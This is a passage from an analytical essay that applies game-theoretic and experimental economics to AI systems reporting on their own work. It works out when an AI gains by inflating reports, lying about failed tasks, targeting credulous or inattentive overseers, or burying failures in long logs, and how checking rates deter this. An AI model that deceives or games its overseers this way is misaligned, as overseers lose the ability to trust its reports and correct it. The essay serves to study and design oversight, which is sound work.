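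Credulity still hurts the overseer who has it. Any single overseer who learns to discount the AI's reports correctly cuts their own loss to zero. But if the AI detects that credulous overseers have become rarer, it inflates its reports more, and the remaining credulous overseers lose more.

### When the AI's misses cancel

The threshold disappears when the AI sends one report to a pool of customers and cares only about the average grant. That average matches the AI's ideal at any α above zero, so the AI's loss is zero, compared with b² if it commits to honesty.

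With a pool of customers, the AI always gains from misreporting, but extra credulity doesn't increase that gain. Customers still lose b²/α on average. The AI gains 0.01 whether it exploits one customer in ten or nine in ten, but it does about nine times as much harm on average when it exploits one in ten.

Kartik and colleagues apply this to the regulation of banks whose analysts have reasons to please corporate clients. If all investors were strategic, the analysts' bias would only make their research less informative, and the bank itself would want to separate research from its corporate business. When some investors are credulous, the bank profits from the bias, so regulators may have to require the separation. A developer that sells an agent to many customers, and shares the agent's interest in wider autonomy, would have a similar reason to leave the agent's bias uncorrected.

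### How much depends on the model

The table's row for α = 0.1 holds only if the scale is unbounded. On a scale from 0 to 1, even an AI whose work is worthless would have to report 1.0, and Ottaviani and Squintani's partly revealing equilibrium does not exist. The bounded scale also weakens the pool result. If the work merits 0.5 and credulous customers can grant no more than 1, at least a fifth of all customers must be credulous for the average to reach 0.6.

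Where the equilibrium exists, its cutoffs give the following expected losses for a single overseer, again with b = 0.1. The first row shows the most informative outcome when all overseers are strategic.

| Chance α that the overseer is credulous | AI's loss | Overseer's average loss | Loss of a credulous overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 0.031 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.035 |
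| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

At α = 0.5 the AI's loss is again exactly b², so the threshold is the same on a bounded scale. But the AI also does better in all the other rows than it would with only strategic overseers. That may be the fairer comparison, since an AI can rarely commit to honesty, and it shows credulity benefiting the AI well before α reaches 0.5.

Credulity has mixed effects on overseers. When overseers have a one-in-four chance of being credulous, they do slightly worse on average than when none are, and the credulous ones do very badly. If all overseers are credulous, they lose less than a third of what they would if all were strategic. Ottaviani and Squintani prove this last comparison for their model in general. Overseers lose less from handing the decision to a slightly biased AI than from the loss of information that conflicting interests cause. This disconcerting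 result depends on the bias being small, with the AI wanting only a little more autonomy than its work merits.

Credulity changes nothing in the less plausible equilibrium where the AI uses only the reports "0.15" and "0.65". At α = 0.5, the AI loses 0.041 in that equilibrium instead of 0.010, so the payoff gain from credulity depends on which equilibrium is played.

The formulas also assume that the AI knows α. Suppose the true share of credulous overseers is 0.1, but the AI believes it is 0.5 and strategic overseers know this. The AI then adds 0.2 instead of 1.0, and strategic overseers subtract 0.2. On an unbounded scale, the AI loses 0.01 instead of the 0.09 it would lose if it knew the true share, and the average overseer loses 0.004 instead of 0.10. An AI that overestimates the credulous share exaggerates less, which reduces both its own loss and the average overseer's. The threshold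 of one half therefore applies to the share the AI believes is credulous, provided strategic overseers know that belief.

### An AI that always wants more

Everything so far assumes that the AI dislikes having too much autonomy. This is the assumption most worth doubting, because a credulous overseer can never give too much to an AI that wants resources or the highest possible rating.

Weakening the assumption a little makes misreporting less attractive. If undershooting reduces the AI's payoff four times as much as overshooting by the same amount, the AI inflates its reports further, and α has to exceed two thirds before it does better than under committed honesty. Dropping the assumption altogether makes misreporting more attractive. Suppose the AI's payoff is the autonomy it gets, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest equilibrium, it reports 1.0 whatever its work is like. Strategic overseers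 learn nothing from the report and grant 0.5, while credulous ones grant 1. The average grant is 0.5 + α/2, compared with 0.5 under committed honesty.

So the AI gains on average from any credulity at all, and gains more as α rises. The overseers' average loss is 1/12 + α/4, which rises with α too. There is no overshoot left to restrain the AI, and strategic overseers no longer benefit from having credulous colleagues. (An AI with excellent work can still lose. At α = 0.2 every AI gets 0.6 on average, including one that merits 0.9.)

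In practice, misreporting may take effort or risk exposure. *Propaganda and credulity* (Little, 2017) models a government that always wants more support and can inflate a public signal of its performance by m at a cost c(m). Strategic citizens subtract the inflation they expect, but the government could still gain support by inflating more than that. It therefore inflates until the cost of one more unit equals the gain, whether or not anyone is credulous. If nobody is, citizens subtract all the inflation, and the government bears the cost without gaining support.

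With a fully credulous share α, and citizens who decide independently, the government's equilibrium gain is αm − c(m). If the cost is proportional to m², then c(m) equals m/2 at the level the government chooses, and the gain is (α − ½)m. The gain is positive only when α exceeds one half, the same threshold as before, though here that is partly because the cost is squared; a cubic cost would make it one third. Unlike before, total harm rises with α, because the amount of inflation doesn't depend on α and each additional credulous citizen is misled by the same amount.

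In Little's model, citizens also want to act like one another, and reviewers on an oversight team may do the same if they don't like to stand out. Strategic citizens know that credulous ones will follow the signal, so they move their own actions towards it. If the weight on matching others, λ, is 0.75 and the credulous share, α, is one fifth, the average response to inflation is α/(1 − λ(1 − α)), or one half. A minority of credulous reviewers could therefore have the effect of a much larger group, without changing the other reviewers' beliefs.

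### An AI that can tell who is credulous

In the single-overseer model, the AI has to send the same report whether the overseer is credulous or strategic. But an AI that has talked with its overseer for months may have learned which type it faces. In one experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a language model talked with some users who were open to manipulation and others who were not. The conversations started identically, so the model could distinguish the users only by talking to them. After training, 75 percent of its conversations with the manipulable users were harmful, compared with 20 percent of those with the other users.

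In theory, this ability to recognise overseers can leave the AI worse off. The AI tells a credulous overseer x + b and gets its ideal outcome. But a strategic overseer who knows that the AI can recognise them also knows that the risk of overshooting no longer restrains it. The AI can then convey to them only which interval x falls in, as in Crawford and Sobel. On the scale from 0 to 1 with b = 0.1 and α = 0.5, recognising overseers raises the AI's expected loss from 0.010 to 0.021. The average overseer's loss also rises slightly, from 0.018 to 0.020, although credulous overseers do much better because the AI no longer sends them figures meant for someone more sceptical.

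Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, describe the general mechanism for two rational audiences. A firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands can't credibly tell its bond-raters privately that profits are high, or its union that they are low. A public statement to both can be credible, because the firm is tempted to overstate profits to the bond-raters but understate them to the union. In their model, a sender that has an incentive to be honest with each audience in private also has one in public, but the reverse doesn't always hold. An AI that addresses credulous and strategic overseers separately loses the credibility that came from addressing them together.

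The AI gives this up only if strategic overseers know it can tell who is credulous. If they think it can't, they keep subtracting b/α from its reports. The AI can then send them x + b/α + b and send credulous overseers x + b. As long as the scale extends far enough for these reports, the AI gets its ideal outcome from both groups, and its loss falls to zero at any α. Secretly knowing who is credulous is therefore worth more to this AI than credulity itself. When few overseers are credulous, most of the gain comes from no longer having to overshoot its ideal outcome with them.

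Stock analysts seem to do something of this kind. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, find that analysts who distort strategically issue overly positive recommendations, which can attract small investors, alongside less optimistic forecasts. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, looked for cases where an analyst publicly recommended a stock while fund managers connected to that analyst sold it. Managers were more likely to vote for such analysts in industry competitions, and the recommended stocks that voting managers bought did better than the ones they sold. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with analysts privately telling managers something different from what they recommend in public. It also shows a limit of the model above, because these analysts want something from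 the fund managers and so have a reason to inform them well, which keeps their private talk with this sophisticated audience from becoming vague.

An AI that always wants more has no such restraint to lose. The closest analogy is a seller who can identify customers who misjudge their own behaviour, as in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017). In the paper's example, a monopoly bank sets an overdraft fee, and naive customers overdraw by $2 more than they expect. If a quarter of customers are naive and the bank can't tell which, it charges 50 cents per dollar overdrawn, and each naive customer ends up $1 worse off than with no account. If it can tell, it charges naive customers $2 per dollar and they end up $4 worse off, while sophisticated customers pay no overdraft fee and are no better or worse off than before. Naive customers are therefore better off when the bank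 can't tell them from sophisticated ones, whereas an AI that dislikes overshooting exaggerates most to naive people when it can't tell them from sceptical ones.

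## What if the overseer's problem is limited attention?

In the models so far, an overseer can believe too much but can never verify a report before acting on it. Real overseers can usually verify something. An engineer whose AI agent reports a finished task can rerun the tests or read the code, but this takes time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that supervising an agent step by step interrupts long tasks and can turn automation into a stream of approval prompts. Much of the value of AI agents depends on people not inspecting everything they do.

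An overseer with limited attention may approve a report without checking or believing it. They may know exactly how often the AI lies but find checking every claim more burdensome than the occasional undetected failure. Unlike a credulous overseer, who believes the AI however often it lies, they have a reason to check more when lies become common.

### A game with optional checks

Economists model this kind of conflict as an inspection game. The version below is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real system. An AI agent attempts a task and knows whether it succeeded. If it failed, it can admit this and get 0, or report success and gain g if the overseer approves the work. The overseer checks a report of success with probability c. A check exposes a lie with probability d, in which case the AI loses L. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) likewise lets an inspection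 miss a violation. This AI always wants approval, so it can't overshoot.

AI's expected gain from a lie = (1 − cd)g − cdL

Lying is therefore worthwhile only if cd < g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 4, the chance of exposure must be below 20 percent. If a check catches 80 percent of lies (d = 0.8), lying is worthwhile when the overseer checks fewer than 25 percent of the reports.

The quality of checks matters as much as their number. If d were below 0.2, the AI would benefit from lying even if the overseer checked everything. People do sometimes check diligently without finding the fault, as the 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did when they oversaw coding agents. The penalty matters too. If the AI lost only the overseer's approval when a lie was exposed, it would benefit from lying unless the overseer caught every lie.

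### What a rational overseer does

Suppose a check takes the overseer effort k = 1, an undetected failure does harm H = 20, and the AI fails at 20 percent of its tasks. Suppose also that the overseer would rather approve an unchecked report than reject it.

If the AI lies after a share q of its failures, the overseer receives 80 true reports of success and 20q false ones for every 100 tasks. Checking a false report prevents an expected harm of 0.8 × 20 = 16, so checking is worthwhile when more than one report in 16 is false. Setting 20q/(80 + 20q) equal to 1/16 gives q = 4/15, so the overseer should check if the AI lies after more than about 27 percent of its failures.

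In the only equilibrium, the AI lies after 27 percent of its failures and the overseer checks 25 percent of the reports, so the AI's expected gain from a lie is zero. If the AI lied less often, the overseer would stop checking, and the AI would gain from lying. If it lied more often, the overseer would check every report, and the AI would not gain from lying.

If the cost of a check, k, doubles, the overseer will tolerate one false report in eight, and the AI lies after about 57 percent of its failures. The overseer still checks 25 percent of reports, because the rate that makes the AI indifferent to lying depends only on g, L and d. The AI therefore lies more than twice as often and still gains nothing from it, while the overseer's expected loss per task rises from 1.07 to 2.29. This makes how often an AI lies a poor guide to whether it benefits from lying. The AI gains from lying only if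 k rises above 3.2, because then the overseer would not check even if the AI lied after every failure, and each lie would earn the AI 1.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, describe the standard inspection game, in which citizens may commit crimes and inspectors may give up some payoff to look for them. In equilibrium, each side's behavior depends only on the other side's payoffs, so a heavier penalty reduces inspections but does not change the crime rate. In the AI example, raising L from 4 to 9 would halve the checking rate to 12.5 percent, and the AI would still lie after 27 percent of its failures.

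The same logic applies when the overseer is another AI. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a "solver" that may give persuasive wrong answers and an "auditor" that may spend resources checking them. For typical rewards, the only equilibrium is again mixed, and a heavier penalty for the solver again reduces auditing. Training does not generally settle into this equilibrium, so the researchers adjust the rewards as the two models learn. In experiments with small coding models, these adjustments reduced wrong answers by as much as 52 percent.

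### Do people check the way the theory predicts?

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the prediction about penalties in a laboratory experiment with 196 people. Some could steal money from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. When the penalty rose from 6 points to 25, theory predicted that inspections would fall from 83 to 20 percent and that theft would stay at 50 percent. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft also fell.

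In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) varied the inspectors' incentives in an experiment with 200 people. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as theory predicts, but they also increased inspections, which in theory should not have changed.

These results support the claim that the AI lies more when checking takes more effort, but they cast doubt on the claim that the checking rate stays at 25 percent. People seem to respond to their own payoffs as well as to their opponent's incentives. If k doubled and the overseer's checking rate fell to 20 percent, each lie would earn the AI 0.2 on average until the overseer noticed and adjusted. The result that the AI makes zero profit from lying therefore applies to overseers who have fully adjusted.

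They may also adjust in the wrong direction. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate populations in which people copy whoever is doing better. When inspectors are very few compared with citizens, the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime is rare enough that inspectors do better by not inspecting, they stop, and every citizen ends up a criminal. If crime is common, it dies out. The model is crude, since a strategy that nobody uses any more can never return. Still, a few people who oversee a great many agents could plausibly make the same mistake, because they would learn from an early run of honest reports that checking is a waste of time.

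If the overseer could commit to a checking rate slightly above 25 percent, the AI would stop lying and the overseer would lose about 0.2 per task instead of 1.07. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves a similar result for an inspector with a limited number of visits, for example to a site that holds nuclear material. If the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain. Without commitment, the AI's honesty wouldn't last, because once the AI is honest, every check seems pointless to the overseer.

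### When some overseers never check

If a share α of overseers approve every report without checking it, they behave like credulous overseers, whatever they believe. The AI can't tell who they are, so its choice to lie depends only on the average checking rate. The other overseers can keep that rate at 25 percent by checking a share 0.25/(1 − α) of their reports, which reaches 100 percent when α is 75 percent. If α is any higher, the average falls below 25 percent even when they check everything, and the AI lies after every failure.

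| Share α who never check | Checking rate of the others | Failures followed by a lie | AI's gain per failure | Average overseer's loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 27% | 0 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 0 | 1.07 |
| 70% | 83% | 27% | 0 | 1.07 |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 0.2 | 3.56 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 3.78 |
| 100% | – | 100% | 1.0 | 4.00 |

Below the threshold, inattention makes no overseer worse off. The overseers who check are indifferent between checking and not checking, so those who never check do equally well. Above it, the average loss more than triples. An organisation could therefore become steadily less attentive for a long time with no increase in lies, until it crosses the threshold and lies increase sharply.

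The threshold depends on d and L. If checks found only 40 percent of lies instead of 80, the average checking rate would have to be 50 percent to deter lying, and lying would pay once half the overseers never checked. If d stayed at 0.8 but L fell from 4 to 1, lying would pay at any α above 37.5 percent.

This reassurance depends on three assumptions. The most fragile is probably that attentive overseers notice how inattentive their colleagues are and compensate. The economist Spurlino ran experiments in which players could acquire costly information, and found that they were much less strategically sophisticated than theory assumes, largely because they struggled to predict what their opponents knew. If the attentive overseers in the example kept checking 25 percent of their reports, lying would be advantageous at any α above zero.

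The AI must also be unable to tell who checks. If it could, it would lie after every failure to the people who never check, and would earn α per failure on average, however small α was.

Finally, the overseer must still benefit from approving unchecked reports. When the AI lies after every failure, a fifth of its reports are false, so approving them all is worthwhile only if a genuine success is worth more than 5 to the overseer. If the overseer instead rejected every unchecked report, a lie could succeed only when a check missed it. The AI's expected gain from lying would be c(0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4), or −3c, so it would never benefit from lying. But the overseer would also reject most of the AI's good work unless it checked often.

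### Attention as something to spend

In the inspection game, a check is all or nothing. In models of rational inattention, which began with the economist Christopher Sims, people choose how much information to take in. They weigh better decisions against the attention required, which is usually measured by how much the information reduces their uncertainty.

In these models a person can rationally follow advice that is worse than their own judgement. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts an AI's answer if its chance of being right is at least their own chance minus an allowance for effort. If that allowance is 5 percentage points, someone who knows they would be right 85 percent of the time after thinking it through will still follow an AI they know is right 82 percent of the time.

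In published models of persuasion, a sender often gains by telling inattentive people more. In Dall'Ara (2024), *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, the sender wants the receiver to take a certain action whatever the state, and chooses in advance what its reports will reveal. The receiver then decides how hard to try to read them. Under fairly general conditions, the sender's best policy is to reveal low states exactly and lump high ones together. The sender reveals more when attention takes a little effort than when it takes none, because a receiver won't make the effort to read an uninformative report.

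Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, also find that higher attention costs tend to make disclosure more informative. In the inspection game, higher costs lead to more lying, partly because the AI gets its approval unless someone looks, so it benefits from being ignored. Dall'Ara's receiver falls back on their prior beliefs when they don't pay attention, so the sender has to get their attention to change a "no" into a "yes". The results also differ because the senders in Dall'Ara's and Bloedel and Segal's models bind themselves to a reporting policy before they learn the state, which an AI reporting on its own work generally can't do. Bloedel and Segal find that without commitment the sender's incentive to exaggerate hinders communication, and they add in their 2019 slides, *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, that this happens even when the two sides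 agree about the best action.

A sender may also benefit from making information harder to process. In Bloedel and Segal's model, a sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's may supply a lot of detail specifically about the states in which they disagree, so that the receiver makes mistakes. An AI could similarly bury one failed test in a very long log. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, shows that a firm required to disclose information may deliberately overload its customers, defeating the purpose of the requirement.

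*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) provides laboratory evidence for this too. Senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and profited because receivers made systematic mistakes reading them. Receivers who understood the sender's motives would have treated needless complexity as a bad sign. Jin and colleagues suggest that many did not, in which case the profit came from receivers' naivety as well as their limited attention.

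### Costly attention is not the same as automation bias

An overseer who approves nearly everything unchecked may have automation bias, or may have worked out that checking isn't worth it. Only the biased overseer checks less than their own interests justify. In the example above, a rational overseer who learned that the AI lies after every failure would start checking every report, while a biased one would check about as rarely as before.

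This bias is hard to detect from behavior alone. If the harm from an undetected failure doubles to 40, a biased overseer might not react. A rational one would also keep checking 25 percent of reports, because the AI would respond to the higher stakes by lying after only 13 percent of its failures. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to hold the AI's error rate fixed while changing the stakes or the cost of a check.

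Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on whose interests count. An employee does all the work of a check but bears perhaps only a quarter of the harm from a missed failure. With k = 1 and a personal stake of 5 instead of 20, a check would be worth at most 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.8 to them, even if the AI always lied. They would rationally never check, and the AI would gain 1 from every lie. To their employer this would look like automation bias, but warnings about automation bias wouldn't change it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) draws a related distinction for people who receive AI advice before deciding how much to find out for themselves. They choose what is best for them after accounting for the effort, which can make their final decisions better or worse.

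### Overseers who infer too little

Some errors of reasoning create no incentive to exaggerate. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) describes people who correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The name comes from the "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction overpays because they overlook what the lower bids imply about the object's value.

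In one of their examples, a car costs $1,000. It is equally likely to be a lemon, which is worth nothing, or a good car, which is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the owner of a lemon will sell for $1,000. A buyer who ignores this thinks the car is worth $1,500 on average, buys it, and gets a lemon.

The degree of the error is χ, which runs from 0 for a fully rational person to 1 for a "fully cursed" one. After observing an action, a person's belief is

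χ × (belief before) + (1 − χ) × (correct belief after)

A cursed overseer therefore reacts too weakly to reports, whereas a credulous one reacts too strongly. If a report should convince the overseer that the AI's work merits 0.9, and the average is 0.5, an overseer with χ = 0.5 grants only 0.7. A fully cursed overseer grants 0.5 whatever the report says, so the AI gains nothing by exaggerating. Similarly, Eyster and Rabin prove that no one sends a costly signal to a fully cursed receiver.

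In the inspection game, this error even helps protect the overseer from lies. Before any report, the chance of failure is 20 percent. A cursed overseer puts some weight on that figure even after a report of success, so they overestimate the risk and check more readily. With χ = 0.2 and the original numbers, the AI lies after about 12 percent of its failures instead of 27 percent. If χ is above 0.31, the overseer checks every report of success even when the AI never lies, which is safe but wasteful.

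Cursed overseers do reward silence. Suppose an AI can't state a false figure for the quality of its work but can decline to give one. A rational overseer assumes the worst about a silent AI, so every AI except the worst prefers to speak. A cursed overseer thinks that some good AIs stay silent too. Eyster and Rabin's model, adapted to this case, implies that every AI whose work quality is below χ/(1 + χ) stays silent. At χ = 0.5, this is the bottom third, and the overseer estimates the quality of each one's work at 0.33, although the average is 0.17.

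Eyster and Rabin find this pattern in an experiment from 1989, in which sellers could reveal or conceal the value of an object but could not misstate it. Sellers concealed the value in 85 of 240 cases. In those cases, the objects were worth 31 cents on average, and buyers paid 39. Even buyers who had played more than ten times paid 27 cents for objects worth 23.

It is less clear how a cursed person thinks. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) treats cursedness as a failure to connect an action with the facts behind it, rather than a literal belief that others act without regard to what they know. It cites evidence against the literal belief from an experiment in which people bid against computer players that copied their own past bids. If this account is right, explaining an AI's incentives to its overseers may not be enough to correct the error.

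The error may also not extend to reports that an overseer has read. Eyster and Rabin themselves expect people to think harder about actions they have observed than about ones they have only imagined. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) builds this into the theory. Its players learn from events they observe and neglect only what they could infer from hypothetical ones, so an overseer would draw the right conclusion from an AI's silence. But the buyers in the 1989 experiment could see which sellers had concealed the value, and they still paid too much.

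## Do people in experiments trust biased reports more than theory allows?

We can't tell from theory whether people will rely too much or too little on a biased report, but laboratory experiments can help, because the experimenter sets the bias and knows the true state. Economists have paid students to play versions of Crawford and Sobel's game since the 1990s. As theory predicts, reports become less informative as the bias grows. But economists also find what they call overcommunication, in which senders reveal more, and receivers rely more on what they hear, than the most informative equilibrium allows.

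### A game with five numbers

Several later studies build on an experiment that Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a number x, which was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent one of these numbers to an anonymous receiver. (A sender could also name several numbers and let the computer send one at random.) The receiver then chose a whole number y from 1 to 9. Their payoffs, in points, were

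receiver's payoff = 110 − 10|x − y|^1.4

sender's payoff = 110 − 10|x + b − y|^1.4

Losses grew more than proportionally with the size of the miss, but more slowly than squared losses would. Both players knew b. The computer assigned roles anew each round and never paired the same two people twice. After every round, both players saw the true number, the report and the action.

Cai and Wang used four biases. The states are far enough apart that full honesty is an equilibrium at a bias of 0.5. At 1.2, the most informative equilibrium separates only 1 and 3 from the higher numbers, and at 2 it separates only 1 from the rest. At 4, the reports should convey nothing and the receiver should always choose 5. Each cell below gives the predicted correlation, then the observed one.

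| Bias b | State and report | Report and action | State and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

The correlation between state and report measures how much senders reveal, and the correlation between report and action measures how heavily receivers rely on the report. Both are higher than predicted at every bias above 0.5.

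The evidence is clearest at a bias of 4, where the predicted correlation between state and report is zero however senders word their reports. At the two middle biases, 1.2 and 2, the prediction depends on the wording. Cai and Wang assume that a sender who treats 1 and 3 alike picks between those two numbers at random. If the sender instead always said "1" for the low group and "9" for the high group, the reports would reveal no more information, but the predicted correlation would rise to 0.87 at a bias of 1.2 and 0.71 at a bias of 2, almost as high as the observed figures.

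At the middle biases, actions also tracked the truth less closely than predicted, even though senders revealed so much in their reports and receivers trusted them so much. Senders exaggerated by different amounts and receivers discounted by different amounts, so they often misread each other.

Receivers who rely on reports more than the equilibrium allows aren't necessarily making a mistake, because they should rely on reports more if senders reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. Overtrust means relying on a report more than its actual informativeness warrants, and we can check for it in the 580 rounds with a bias of 4. Cai and Wang calculated the receivers' best actions from what senders actually did, apparently in the largest session, which supplied 496 of those rounds.

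| Report | Times sent | Average true state | Best action | Average action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.6 |

Receivers chose 5.6 on average, while the true state averaged 4.9. Strategic receivers would have been right on average, so this is overtrust, though it is fairly modest given that senders wanted choices 4 above the true state. Carelessness could explain some of the excess after low reports, because random choices pull the average towards 5. But it can't explain the excess after "9", where random choices would have pulled the average down.

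### Who gained from the trust

Cai and Wang stress that average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium prediction. At a bias of 4, players earned 51.4 points on average across both roles, against a predicted 50.5. But senders earned more than predicted (36.9 instead of 29.5), and receivers earned less (65.8 instead of 71.6). Receivers would have done better to ignore the reports and choose 5 every time.

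Cai and Wang also calculated what different senders would have earned against the people in their largest session. A sender who always told the truth would have earned 22.8 points. One who added 4 to the true number, up to the maximum of 9, would have earned 46.1, and one who always said "9" would have earned 48.7. If every receiver had been strategic, all of these senders would have earned 29.5. Exaggerating therefore earned about twice as much as telling the truth, but only because receivers acted on the messages.

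The reports contained useful information, but a receiver who believed them all would have done worse than one who ignored them. Believing every report would have earned 58.2 points, ignoring them all 71.6, and making the best use of them 76.6.

### Reasoning a few steps ahead

One explanation for these results is that people think only a few steps ahead. In a level-k model, each person assumes the others think one step less than they do. The model starts with a sender who tells the truth.

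With squared losses, the steps are the same ones that made full honesty unravel. A receiver who expects the truth believes the report, a sender who expects to be believed adds b, a receiver who expects that subtracts b, and so on. Here, though, each person stops at some step.

Suppose the sender has taken j steps and the receiver k, on a scale long enough for the reports. The receiver's action is then

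y = x + (j − k)b

so the receiver loses (j − k)²b² and the sender loses (j − k − 1)²b². The receiver does best when both have taken the same number of steps. The sender does best when exactly one step ahead, and then gets its ideal outcome. A sender who is three steps ahead has outsmarted itself, and loses four times as much as an honest sender whom the receiver believes.

When the scale is short and the bias is large, a few steps of reasoning beyond simple honesty and belief lead to babbling, where the report no longer affects the receiver's choice. In Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 4, this takes two steps. At the first, a sender who expects to be believed reports 5, 7, 9, 9 and 9 for the five states, and a receiver who expects these reports answers "5" with 1, "7" with 3 and "9" with 7. At the second, a sender who expects those answers can do no better than say "9" in every state, and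 a receiver who expects this ignores the report and chooses 5.

Level numbers aren't comparable across papers. Cai and Wang call the believing receiver level 0. The survey by Blume and colleagues describes another model, which starts with a truthful sender and a receiver who chooses at random. In that model, the believing receiver is level 1, and the sender who exploits that belief is level 2.

Cai and Wang classified the 32 people in their largest session by the pattern that at least 60 percent of their choices fitted. As senders, two were honest, eight added 4 to the true number, ten always said "9", and four came closest to the best reply to actual receivers. As receivers, three believed the reports, three discounted them by one step, eleven ignored them, and nine came closest to the best reply. The rest fitted no pattern. The fully credulous share α was therefore only about one in ten.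 Both honest senders were among the three receivers who believed the reports, as if they expected others to behave as they did.

The mixture also helps explain why average payoffs stayed near the equilibrium. Believers earn more than the equilibrium payoff when they meet an honest sender and less when they meet an exaggerator. To match the data, though, Cai and Wang had to assume that the people who fitted no pattern chose at random half the time.

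They also tested a rival model, quantal response equilibrium, in which people predict one another correctly but make mistakes when choosing. It reproduces the correlations quite well, but it predicts that senders earn 23.5 points, less than in the standard equilibrium. Senders in the largest session earned 37.4. Mistakes alone don't explain why receivers lost and senders gained. The explanation seems to require that receivers expect more honesty than they get.

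### Watching senders decide

In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) looked for evidence of step-by-step reasoning in senders' eye movements. Their game used the numbers 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2, with all the payoffs shown on the screen. Every few milliseconds, a camera recorded where the sender was looking.

Senders overcommunicated again. They looked at their own payoffs more than at the receiver's, and spent too much time on the row for the true state, which suggests they didn't fully take the perspective of someone who can't see that state. Their gaze also matched their reports. Senders who reported honestly tended to look at the payoffs for action x, while those who reasoned one step further looked at the payoffs for x + b.

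Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or mental effort. Wang and colleagues think the eye movements fit effort better, because it isn't obvious why guilt would make people look at the payoffs needed for a particular number of reasoning steps. They call the study exploratory, and their equipment could track only one or two participants at a time.

The senders' eye data revealed a good deal about the truth that their reports left out. Wang and colleagues estimate that receivers would have earned 16 to 21 percent more if they could have used this data along with the reports.

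Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated the five-number game with students in Taiwan and again found overcommunication. The same 118 students then played a simpler version with three numbers, and their behavior moved closer to the equilibrium. The share of senders who simply added the bias fell from 39 to 25 percent, and more senders reasoned a step further. About one in eight was honest in both versions. Hsieh and Wang attribute the change to the simpler game, but everyone played the harder game first, so practice may have contributed.

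### Do people dislike lying, or do they misjudge each other?

Senders might overcommunicate because they dislike lying. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy, people were less willing to gain at someone else's expense if doing so required a lie. This dislike, which can be represented in Kartik and colleagues' model, would make reports more informative even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Alternatively, senders might care only about money but misjudge how receivers will respond.

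*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) compares these explanations with an experiment in Hong Kong. The sender sees a colour, which is equally likely to be Blue or Green, and says "Blue", "Green" or "either Blue or Green". The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. The table shows what each choice pays the two players.

| Receiver's choice | Sender's payoff if Blue | Receiver's payoff if Blue | Sender's payoff if Green | Receiver's payoff if Green |
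|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A sender who sees Blue wants the receiver to know it, but one who sees Green doesn't, because the receiver would then choose Y and leave the sender with 10. If receivers believed "Blue", a sender who saw Green could say it and get 30. So in equilibrium the receiver learns nothing and chooses the safe action Z, which pays 50.

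In the main treatment, 160 students played in teams of two. Before choosing a message, each sender wrote how they thought the receivers would respond to every message, which one they suggested sending, and why. Teammates read each other's answers, and then each chose a message. The computer sent one of the two at random, so both had a reason to argue for the message they thought best. The written exchanges gave the researchers a record of the senders' beliefs and motives.

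Receivers earned 57.6 points on average, significantly more than 50, so overcommunication occurred. But 85 percent of senders' messages were the most profitable given what the sender expected receivers to do. Senders expected receivers to choose Z whatever they heard, as the equilibrium requires, only 7 percent of the time. They most often expected receivers to take messages literally (42 percent). Concern about payoffs appeared in 95 percent of the written explanations and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in only 6 percent.

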